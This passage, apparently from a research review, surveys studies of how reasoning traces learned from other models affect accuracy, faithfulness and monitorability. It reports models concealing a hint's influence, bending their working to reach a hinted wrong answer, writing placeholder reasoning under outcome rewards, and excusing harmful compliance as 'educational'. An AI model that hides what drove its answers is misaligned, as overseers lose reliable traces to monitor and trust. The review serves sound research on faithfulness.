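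*Beyond the Answer*, which uses supporting documents to edit a student model's drafts, tested how much the drafts matter. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and tested it on both MuSiQue and another such set, 2Wiki. After training on edited drafts, the model got 58.4% right on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2Wiki. When the editor instead wrote new traces without seeing the drafts, the model got 55.4% on MuSiQue and 48.3% on 2Wiki. The 2Wiki score was below the 51.6% it got before any training, so testing only on MuSiQue would have missed most of the harm.

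The method uses a frozen copy of the student to pick traces, favouring those after which the copy assigns a high probability to the correct answer. A high probability does not show that the answer depends on the trace, because the copy also sees the question and the documents and may find the answer from those alone. A trace that simply states the answer could also score very well.

*TraceForge* writes new traces for a teacher's answers in the style of the student's model family. Its author tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 coding examples from Claude Fable 5, once with Fable's own traces and once with the new ones. The new traces raised the final score on two programming benchmarks, from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ (six more problems out of 164) and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+. Each result comes from a single training run, and with Fable's traces the HumanEval+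 score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training before rising to 64.6%. The author also offers the traces through a data service.

Training on a teacher from the student's own model family does not guarantee high accuracy. The same student scored only 47.0% and 24.6% when it trained on the traces and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its family. Qwen3.8-Max's answers were different too, so the traces may not be the cause of the low scores. A teacher's own ability is a poor guide to how well it teaches. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on several teachers' answers to the same prompts, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student.

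Traces can also be fitted too closely to the student. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that choosing the reasoning steps that are easiest for the student to predict discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way of breaking up a problem. Those steps are hard to predict because the student wouldn't have generated them itself. This is a reason to match the wording to the student without limiting the ideas to those it would generate on its own.

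### Explanations written for a known answer

These comparisons all changed the author or editor of the traces. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, kept the author the same and changed only the information it was given. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote two sets of traces for 935 mathematics problems. It was given only the problem for the first set, while for the second it was also given the correct answer and had to write reasoning that arrived at it, as in STaR's rationalization. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

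The copy trained on ordinary traces got 95.1% of MATH-500 right, almost exactly the original model's score. The copy trained on explanations of known answers got 78.9%. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. The explanations were shorter, but training on ordinary traces cut to the same length still gave a score of 95.0%, so length did not cause the drop.

The explanations differed from the ordinary traces in how soon they gave the answer. About 47% of them stated it within the first fifth of the trace, compared with 27% of the ordinary traces. After training on the explanations, the student also stated the answer early more often on new problems, without being shown the answers. In effect, it had learned to state that 17 × 24 is 408 before doing any multiplication. It also ran out of room before finishing on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

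A small edit removed most of the damage. Training on only the 438 explanations that stated the answer early gave a score of 64.2%. When Lee and colleagues deleted the line where each explanation first gave the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%. They also tried changing the instruction while leaving the answer in view. Telling the model to derive the result before stating it produced traces that raised the score to 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions raised it to about 94%. Seeing the answer therefore did little harm unless the model was also asked to justify it.

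Across eight models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger for models that, when shown the answer, moved it further toward the start of their traces. Explanations by one model also harmed student models from other families. Showing the answer only on problems the model had failed, as STaR does, still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Here, training on text that the model wrote itself clearly did harm. The pirate experiment did almost none, although those models also wrote with an extra instruction that the researchers removed before training. Writing in a pirate's voice doesn't change the order of the reasoning steps, whereas a model that already knows the answer can skip the search for it.

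On-policy distillation can cause the same problem, even though the student writes the text. According to *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), when the teacher is given the answer, its scores for the student's tokens favour justification, and the student learns to write justifications.

But letting a model see the answer while it writes the reasoning sometimes helps. *Beyond the Answer* shows its editor the correct answer when the student's draft got the question wrong, and without these corrections, accuracy on 2Wiki fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. The editor also had the draft to correct and documents to check it against, so it had less need to make up steps that led to the answer. *TraceForge* also generates reasoning from known answers, but it trains the model that writes the reasoning to imitate real traces, which may make its traces less likely to reveal the answer early. In its tests, a student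 trained on these traces scored 59.2% on HumanEval+, while a student trained on traces with the same answers from another method that works backwards from the answer scored 3.7%.

Lee and colleagues didn't test whether their students' answers depended on the traces. A model that states an answer at the start and then justifies it at length might still give a different final answer if the working came out differently, even though it looks unfaithful. The fall in accuracy suggests that these problems needed working that the students no longer did properly. Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without using its trace.

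### Better answers with worse steps

Accuracy can also rise while the trace gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions. Training raised the model's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1%, measured by taking the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

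They then split the traces into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check each step on its own for factual errors. Training raised the share of the student's steps with an error from 30.6% to 50.3%, even though only 17.3% of the teacher's steps had one. On one question about the kidneys, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the trained version confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

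A model judge might be biased against the new style, so two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them. Both found an increase of about 13 points. The increase also remained when the judge wasn't given the correct answer, and when Jiang and colleagues looked only at questions that both versions answered correctly. Filtering traces by their final answers would therefore not have removed the problem.

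The two trends are compatible because grading a multiple-choice answer tests very little of the reasoning. For most of the questions that training turned from wrong to right, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer, so a small shift in probability was enough to put it first. The student also learned to write like an expert, which included making claims about diseases that it lacked the knowledge to get right. This resembles the fine-tuning experiments on unknown facts, except that here the invented facts appear as steps in an argument.

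Part of the rise in errors came from the 4.3% of traces that DeepSeek wrote after being given the correct option. Leaving these out reduced the rise from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a sample of 500 questions. The experiment can't show that the remaining rise came from using another model's traces, because Jiang and colleagues didn't train a student on its own correct traces.

However, errors didn't increase on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions whose explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. Mistral-7B, a much weaker student model, improved in both accuracy and factual reliability when it trained on the medical traces, apparently because it had more to learn from them.

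A false medical claim can still be part of what produced the answer, as with the invented atomic number for osmium. Jiang and colleagues say they did not measure whether the traces reflected the student's computation, but one of their checks comes close to a truncation test. They cut the traces off at successive steps and read the student's probabilities for each option. With no reasoning, the student gave its answer an average probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 before training, and it settled on an answer slightly later in the trace. This counts against the idea that the student had learned to pick an answer and then add reasoning to support it. The student may have become more dependent on its reasoning while that reasoning became less reliable, although the lower starting probability could also just mean that it was less sure.

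### Length without control of effort

A student might also learn to match the length of a teacher's traces without learning when a long trace is worthwhile. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, named this possibility after a Chinese saying about a man who tried to copy the walk of the people of Handan and forgot his own. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and with instruction-tuned versions of those six.

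For each model, Hu and colleagues measured the correlation between trace length and the time people needed for the same problems, which included sums, syllogisms and everyday judgments about causes. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary versions and 0.34 for the distilled students. The students' traces were similar in overall length to R1's, but the students were no closer to R1 in which problems got longer traces. The researchers conclude that the students copied the form of reasoning but not the way it adjusts effort to the problem.

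Distillation reportedly multiplied the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty, but that figure comes from a line fitted to averages for whole models, so it can't show that token counts grew by the same factor on easy and hard problems. Human reaction time is also a debatable measure of difficulty, since a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model. The distilled models were more accurate, averaging 90.0% against 85.7% for the ordinary versions. If they wrote long traces for problems they could have solved without them, truncating those traces would probably leave many answers unchanged, but trace length alone doesn't show that they did.

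Hu and colleagues blame imitation itself, since R1 learned through reinforcement learning and its students only through SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that imitation can teach more than length under the right conditions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 mathematics traces from a larger Qwen3 model, all with verified answers. After one pass through the data, the student had improved at mathematics but little elsewhere. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results.

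On many tests, the student's accuracy fell before it improved. Early in training, its responses became very long and often returned to unproductive ideas. As accuracy recovered, the responses grew shorter and the correct ones included more checking. A model tested during the early stage would have seemed to have lost some of its own skill without learning the other model's. The smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, kept writing long responses and gained little or no accuracy.

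Differences in the models' earlier training may explain some of the disagreement with the off-model experiments. Ren and colleagues used models fresh from pretraining, which had no trained style of reasoning to lose, while the off-model students already had their own. The quality of the traces also mattered. Training on human solutions to the same mathematics problems, which were often short and missing steps, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

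Training on Countdown traces alone made the larger student models better at mathematics, which suggests that they had picked up general habits such as backtracking and checking. But after training on long mathematics traces, models also complied with more harmful requests. They often began with a warning and then gave an excuse, such as "for educational purposes". Excuses appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the long traces and 6% before any training. Over the course of training, compliance rose and fell almost exactly in step with the excuses. The excuses may not have caused the compliance, though. Testing that would require deleting the excuse from the trace and checking whether the model then refused.

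## Comparisons of released models trained in different ways

Some researchers have measured dependence and disclosure directly in released models. These models learned to reason in different ways, but they also differ in size, family and later training, so a gap between two of them usually has more than one possible cause.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared three groups of models. The distilled group was three of the models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The instruction-tuned group was two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model, trained with SFT and human feedback to follow instructions. The third group, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, had also been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Every model answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic and graduate-level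 science, and questions from law-school admission tests, first immediately and then after writing a trace.

The distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reinforcement-trained ones. The distilled models had learned to reason entirely from another model's text. If training on outside text made answers depend less on the reasoning trace, we would expect these models to change their answers less often than the others.

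Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked at what happened during the trace. After each step, they asked for an answer and recorded the probability that the model gave to the option it would eventually choose:

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

If a model has settled on its answer before writing anything, its confidence in that answer should stay flat across the reasoning steps. The instruction-tuned models' confidence was flat on most question sets but varied more on the hard science questions. The distilled models' confidence rose, often jumping sharply at the last step. Among the reinforcement-trained models, Qwen3-32B's confidence stayed mostly flat, while QwQ-32B's shifted more, even when its answer stayed the same.

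Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. But the last step of a trace often states the conclusion, so a model that read its answer from that step would show the same jump even if the earlier steps had no effect.

The accuracy figures help explain the 65%. The table shows how often each of the four 32-billion-parameter models answered correctly, as a percentage, first without a trace and then with one.

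| Question set | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | QwQ, reinforcement-trained | Qwen3, reinforcement-trained | Qwen, distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 19 → 86 |
| Law-school test, reading | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 89 | 86 → 86 |
| Law-school test, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 32 → 89 | 37 → 80 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 42 → 63 | 38 → 61 |

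On three of these four sets, the distilled model's results are similar to those of the two reinforcement-trained models. The exception is common sense, where it scored 19% without a trace, about what guessing among five options would give. It had probably learned many of the answers, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size got 87% right when answering immediately. It could also answer the reading questions without a trace, so something about the shorter common-sense prompts may have caused the low score.

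The two smaller distilled models started near chance on every dataset. A first answer that is nearly a guess will usually change, whether or not the model relies on its trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this uncertainty with normalised entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain and 1 when it spreads its probability evenly. On CommonsenseQA, the distilled models averaged 0.59 before writing anything, compared with 0.14 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for the reinforcement-trained ones.

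A model that needs a trace to improve on a guess still depends on the trace, so the result is evidence against the idea that imitation leaves the trace unused. But it doesn't show that imitation caused the dependence, because DeepSeek's students, unlike the other models, also had no later training on human preferences. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that such training pushes a model to write traces that people like, and that without it the model can use the trace mainly to work out its answer.

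### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

The table also shows that a single model's dependence on its trace varied greatly between question sets. Qwen3-32B gained 57 points from its trace on analytical reasoning and lost one point on common sense. Averaging across question sets therefore hides the cases where a reinforcement-trained model depended on its trace most.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task that models could hardly do without writing. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model follows a list of swaps, writing out the contents of every box after each one. Suppose the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2, so the model writes B, A, C, D. Xin replaces that line with another arrangement, such as D, A, C, B, and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that works from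 the written line gets D, A, B, C, while one that has tracked the boxes internally gets B, A, D, C.

Xin ran this test on 25 open-weight models. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered line through to the answer 16–18% of the time, while those with 14 billion did so 97–100% of the time. Across all 25 models, this rate correlated at 0.99 with how often the model's own steps were correct up to the point of the edit.

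Some of that correlation is automatic, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an altered line forward either. Xin therefore looked separately at problems on which the model had made no mistakes before the edit. Among the 12 models that met this condition on at least half of the problems, larger ones still followed the edit more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Post-training, meaning everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on general text, made almost no difference to the larger models. The table compares Qwen3 models before and after post-training and counts only problems with no mistakes before the edit.

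| Parameters | Followed the edit, before post-training | Followed the edit, after | Own steps correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39% | 44% | 22% → 23% |
| 1.7 billion | 58% | 86% | 53% → 93% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% | 97% → 96% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% | 98% → 89% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% | 100% → 100% |

The only large gap was at 1.7 billion parameters, where the model also became much better at the task. At 4 billion parameters and above, dependence changed by less than 3 points.

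This is the cleanest comparison of released models, since the models in each pair share a size and a starting point. But the task gave post-training little chance to reduce dependence on the trace. Once a problem had four or more swaps, no model did better without a trace than the 1 in 24 expected from guessing. In the toy model of two routes to an answer, the direct route was almost useless here, so shifting weight towards it would have helped little.

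Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace before its reply, and had the models copy a fixed format for their steps. The experiment therefore didn't test the traces that post-training had shaped most. It also can't separate the effects of different kinds of post-training, because it compares models only before and after all the stages.

### A case for reinforcement learning

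Basu and Chakraborty (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They tested 16 models and credited reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with making a model use its steps. They deleted one sentence from a trace, gave the model the rest and asked for the answer again. They define a trace's necessity as the share of its sentences whose deletion changes the answer.

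The table gives the necessity for some of the models on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and solving school mathematics problems.

| Model | How the paper classifies it | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reinforcement-trained | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | Reinforcement-trained | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| "DeepSeek-R1-70B" | Reinforcement-trained | 35.6% | 92.5% |
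| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Writes traces, not reinforcement-trained | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Writes traces, not reinforcement-trained | 6.4% | 88.7% |

The classification is wrong because the two models the paper calls DeepSeek-R1 are, according to its own methods section, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek trained both on R1's outputs, using SFT alone. If their scores are right, they are evidence that training on another model's traces can produce strong dependence, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found.

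That leaves o4-mini as the only reinforcement-trained model in the group. Basu and Chakraborty class Grok-4 as trained without reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that they based this on its behaviour, and its developer has not said whether it used reinforcement learning for the reasoning mode. Grok-4's low necessity therefore can't count as evidence that models without reinforcement learning have low necessity. *Lie to Me*, the survey of hint-following in twelve open-weight models, lists both MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B as reinforcement-trained. If that is correct, GPT-OSS-120B is a direct counterexample.

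The scores are also suspect. A film review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would give its original answer about half the time. O4-mini changed its answer after 88% of deletions, and when it saw only one sentence from its trace, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time. Removing information seems unlikely to make a model pick the opposite label so reliably.

More likely, many replies contained no label that the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty had run into a similar problem with a news-sorting task. A faulty version of their program gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% when they fixed it. The same kind of error could have inflated the mathematics scores of R1's students. For those scores to be right, deleting a single sentence, which might only restate the question, would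 have to change the answer nine times out of ten.

### Why the dependence results disagree

Even with perfect scoring, these tests would sometimes disagree, because they change the trace in different ways. For example, a model might calculate 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." Asking for an immediate answer shows whether the model needs any of this working. Deleting only the first sentence may not change the answer, because the last sentence still contains both 340 and the total. The trace would then have low necessity even if the model had used every sentence when it wrote it.

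Replacing a line is a stronger test, but the result depends on whether the model can correct the error. Xin discusses another study, in which larger models recovered better from errors planted in mathematical traces. In the box task, however, larger models followed altered arrangements more often. The two kinds of error differ in how hard they are to correct. If someone changes 340 to 350, the question still contains 17 × 20, and a capable model can redo that one calculation. To correct an altered box arrangement, it would have to repeat every earlier swap without writing any of them down. A model may therefore ignore a planted error in one task and follow it in another, even if it normally uses its traces the same way in both.

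A student model's ability to recover from misleading reasoning steps can also depend on its teacher. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested this ability and used controlled training experiments to find what affects it. Students of teachers that recovered poorly also recovered poorly, even though their training data contained only correct traces. Reinforcement learning after SFT could improve recovery further.

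All the distilled models in the comparisons above had the same teacher, R1, so their dependence on their traces could come from something particular to R1's traces. Models distilled from another teacher might behave differently. Reinforcement learning that improves recovery from errors could also make a model look less dependent on its trace in any test that plants an error there, even if the model still used its own unaltered steps as much as before.

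### Traces that steer the answer and hide the hint

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran hint tests on the same models. The hint was either a Stanford professor's opinion or a line of metadata that appeared to contain the answer. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer; a bare mention didn't count. The scores below are the share of hint-driven answers whose traces gave the hint as a reason, adjusted for answers that would have changed by chance. In each cell, the first figure is for common-sense questions and the second for graduate science.

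| Model | Professor's opinion | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.02, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B, reinforcement-trained | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.72, 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B, reinforcement-trained | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.68, 0.44 |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from R1 | 0.33, 0.43 | 0.41, 0.17 |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from R1 | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.07, 0.00 |

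The distilled models disclosed the professor's influence about as often as the reinforcement-trained models, and far more often than the instruction-tuned ones. They disclosed the metadata's influence less often than the reinforcement-trained models. Size accounts for some of that gap, since the two smallest distilled models had the lowest scores, but the 32-billion-parameter distilled model also scored below both reinforcement-trained models of its size.

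A student could have learned from R1 which influences to mention, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test R1. The gap could also have come from the reinforcement learning that the other two models received, or from differences in the rest of their training data.

The confidence curves for these cases show that a model's reasoning can help move it to the hinted answer without disclosing the hint's influence. Neither of the two small distilled models had the initial confidence we might expect if the hint alone had settled the answer. Their confidence in the hinted option often rose as the trace went on, although the text never acknowledged the hint.

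By contrast, the reinforcement-trained models' confidence in the hinted option was often high from the start, and it stayed level even when the trace explicitly attributed the answer to the hint. That attribution was accurate, but writing it down had little effect on the answer.

A truncation test would therefore make the small distilled models look safer to monitor than they are, since it can't show that their traces usually leave out the metadata's influence.

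### Disclosure at four stages of training

Testing one model at several points in its training avoids comparing different families. In July 2026, Dhoot did this with OLMo-3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Dhoot tested four checkpoints, one from before any post-training and one each from after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two responses.

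Dhoot chose 100 exam questions that the earliest checkpoint answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Each checkpoint then answered every question 20 times with metadata that hinted at a wrong option, and another model judged whether each trace concealed the hint's influence.

| Checkpoint | How often it followed the hint | How often it concealed a followed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | About 10% | Highest of the four |
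| After SFT | Nearly double that | 43% |
| After preference training | Slightly less than after SFT | Above 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | Lowest of the four | About the same as after preference training |

The earliest checkpoint's high concealment rate mostly reflects bad formatting. In 85% of its concealing responses, it rambled at length without engaging with the metadata, and in most of the others it answered before reasoning or wrote no reasoning. The drop to 43% is therefore partly due to SFT teaching the model to write a usable trace.

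The rise after preference training is more informative, because both checkpoints could write a reasoning trace. After SFT, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and then chose the hinted option anyway. After preference training, it often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign without comment, so that its working led to the hinted option. In other cases it reinterpreted the question to make that option correct. These traces resemble the explanations for known answers that harmed students in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, except that here nobody had asked the model to justify the answer.

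Writing a trace generally helped the model resist the hint, except at the preference-trained checkpoint, where the extra reasoning mainly justified the wrong option.

After reinforcement learning, the model often cited another part of the metadata, such as a listed success rate, instead of the tag with the answer. Dhoot treats this as avoiding an admission, but a different judge might count it as partial disclosure because it shows a reader that the metadata mattered.

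### Who wrote OLMo-3's traces

How far this result applies to outside text depends on who wrote the traces for the SFT stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the SFT data for the family's reasoning models as "synthetic examples with long thinking traces", so language models wrote them. OLMo's own base model probably didn't, because this stage was meant to teach it to reason at length, so the traces almost certainly came from other models.

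On that reading, concealment was lowest right after training on outside traces, and reinforcement learning on the model's own samples barely changed it. These results count against the idea that imitating other models' traces is especially likely to teach concealment. But no version of OLMo-3 was trained with SFT on its own traces instead, and each checkpoint also reflects the earlier training stages. The comparison also doesn't show whether preference training raised concealment through its data or through its different loss.

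OLMo-3's training included outside reasoning well before SFT, which further complicates the comparison. Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model on traces written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. They also used existing solutions to mathematics problems, which GPT-4.1 had edited for clarity, flow and formatting under instructions to preserve all the reasoning. They tried nine ways of rewriting these solutions, and this light edit worked best. In a small trial run, mixing the edited solutions with an equal amount of web text raised accuracy by 5.5 points on competition mathematics and 8.4 points on school mathematics.

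This is close to the careful paraphrase that would isolate an outside editor's effect, but the trial measured only accuracy. If Dhoot's earliest checkpoint is the released base model, all four checkpoints had already trained on rewritten traces, so there is no checkpoint from before that training to compare them with.

Dhoot also doesn't give the model's size or say which branch of the family the later checkpoints belong to. OLMo-3 has a Think branch, which writes long traces, and an Instruct branch, which its developers trained to reply without them. Both went through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. If the checkpoints came from the Instruct branch, SFT did not mainly use reasoning traces, and the result has much less to do with imitation.

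### Disclosure across twelve models

*Lie to Me* covers far more models. It put each of 498 questions to twelve models, once without a hint and six times with different hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the traces in those runs showed the hint's influence. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

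The paper concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. Its data can support only part of this. Size was a poor predictor, accounting for about 7% of the variation between models in a simple linear fit. But the paper didn't test training method in the same way, and its labels wouldn't allow it. It lists all twelve models as having had reinforcement learning and four of them as having had SFT too, so there was no model with SFT alone to compare.

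The published rates average 70% for the eight models listed with reinforcement learning only and 65% for the four listed with both reinforcement learning and SFT. That difference means little, because the ranges overlap almost completely and three of the four models in the second group are among the smaller ones. The labels are also incomplete. The paper lists DeepSeek-R1 as trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT, although DeepSeek trained it on early traces that people and then a language model had reworked.

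One pair of models that the paper cites as evidence for the effect of training method is at least as much evidence for the effect of size. OLMo-3 Think, with 7 billion parameters, disclosed 56.9% of the hints it followed, while OLMo-3.1 Think, with 32 billion, disclosed 81.0%. The larger model also had a longer run of reinforcement learning, but the effect of that training can't be separated from the effect of size.

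The overall rates also depend on which hints each model followed. Disclosure averaged 35.5% when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, and 79.4% when the prompt said the answer came from unauthorised access to a database. A model that mostly follows the second kind will therefore look more open. Weighting every kind of text hint equally lowers DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate from 89.9% to 74.6% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 84.9% to 65.1%.

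Changing the judge also reorders the models. *Lie to Me* scored the traces a second way, using a keyword search and then a panel of three models for unclear cases. This method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, moving Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1 Think from third to ninth. Most of the disagreement between the two methods concerned the professor's opinion and the model's supposed earlier answer.

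Disclosure rates for the same model can differ even more between studies. In *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints it followed, compared with 39% in an early-2025 study that found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* used more explicit hints, a different judge and possibly a later version of R1. For metadata hints alone, it found disclosure rates of 59.3% and 75.7% in the two finished OLMo models, while Dhoot's final checkpoint disclosed fewer than half. Changing the hint's wording, the questions or the judge can therefore shift disclosure by as much as the training stages appeared to.

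## Training experiments that measure whether answers depend on the reasoning

Researchers who train models themselves can avoid many of these problems by changing only the training and keeping the starting model, questions and test fixed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) started with small instruction-tuned models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They measured how much the models' answers depended on their reasoning traces before and after this training, then checked whether a few traces from a stronger model changed the result.

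### Two scores for a trace

Their measure of dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of the truncation test. They cut a trace of T tokens after each token k and record pₖ, the probability that the model gives to its final answer when it has seen the question and only the first k tokens. They compare each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the whole trace, and take the average:

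CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T))

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, here the final answer and anything else. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they don't overlap. If a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.95 throughout the second, the divergence is 0.62 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is 0.31. If the probability starts at 0.9 and rises to 0.95 by the end, CIR is below 0.01.

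CIR is an average over the whole trace, so it also depends on when the answer becomes likely. With the same probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95, a model that finds its answer in the first tenth of the trace and checks it in the rest scores only about 0.06, even though the answer depended on that first tenth. A model that writes filler and reaches its answer only in the last line scores almost ten times as much.

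Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word, then give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. The test doesn't involve the model that wrote the trace, so SR measures how complete the trace is, not how faithful, and a complete trace may have had no effect on that model's answer.

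### Outcome rewards on 40 puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and grades. The tasks included simple equations, small sudokus and a series of operations on a grid of numbers. They mostly chose tasks the model could already do some of the time. The reward depended only on the answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the trace made little difference to the answer. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. On the grid task, accuracy went up while the traces shrank to a list of operations without the resulting grids. Llama 3.2-3B, trained the same way, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" on one number puzzle, a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

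A low CIR could be a fault of the truncation test, so the researchers also trained models on the same tasks without reasoning. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than those that answered immediately. On the other tasks, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. This supports the CIR scores without relying on truncation, because training without traces did not lower average accuracy on the tasks where the traces had seemed to have little effect on the answer.

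CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Under the two-route toy model, we would expect both scores to rise on questions that the language model can't answer directly.

But neither score measures whether the steps are true. One MATH problem asks for the area where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model's trace, which Yu and colleagues present as an example of clearer reasoning, instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area is also 4.5. This could be a coincidence, or the model could have already had the answer and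 described a shape to fit it.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects in the other models too. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, while SR generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter one. All the models were small and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that write much longer traces. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that take images as well as text, where reinforcement learning often lowered the share of responses whose trace was both correct and consistent with the answer.

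### A few traces from a stronger model

The scores may have been low because the model couldn't write useful reasoning for these tasks, so reinforcement learning had none to reinforce. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both ended near zero. They instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions with clear intermediate steps from which a student could learn the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before.

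| Traces used for SFT | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
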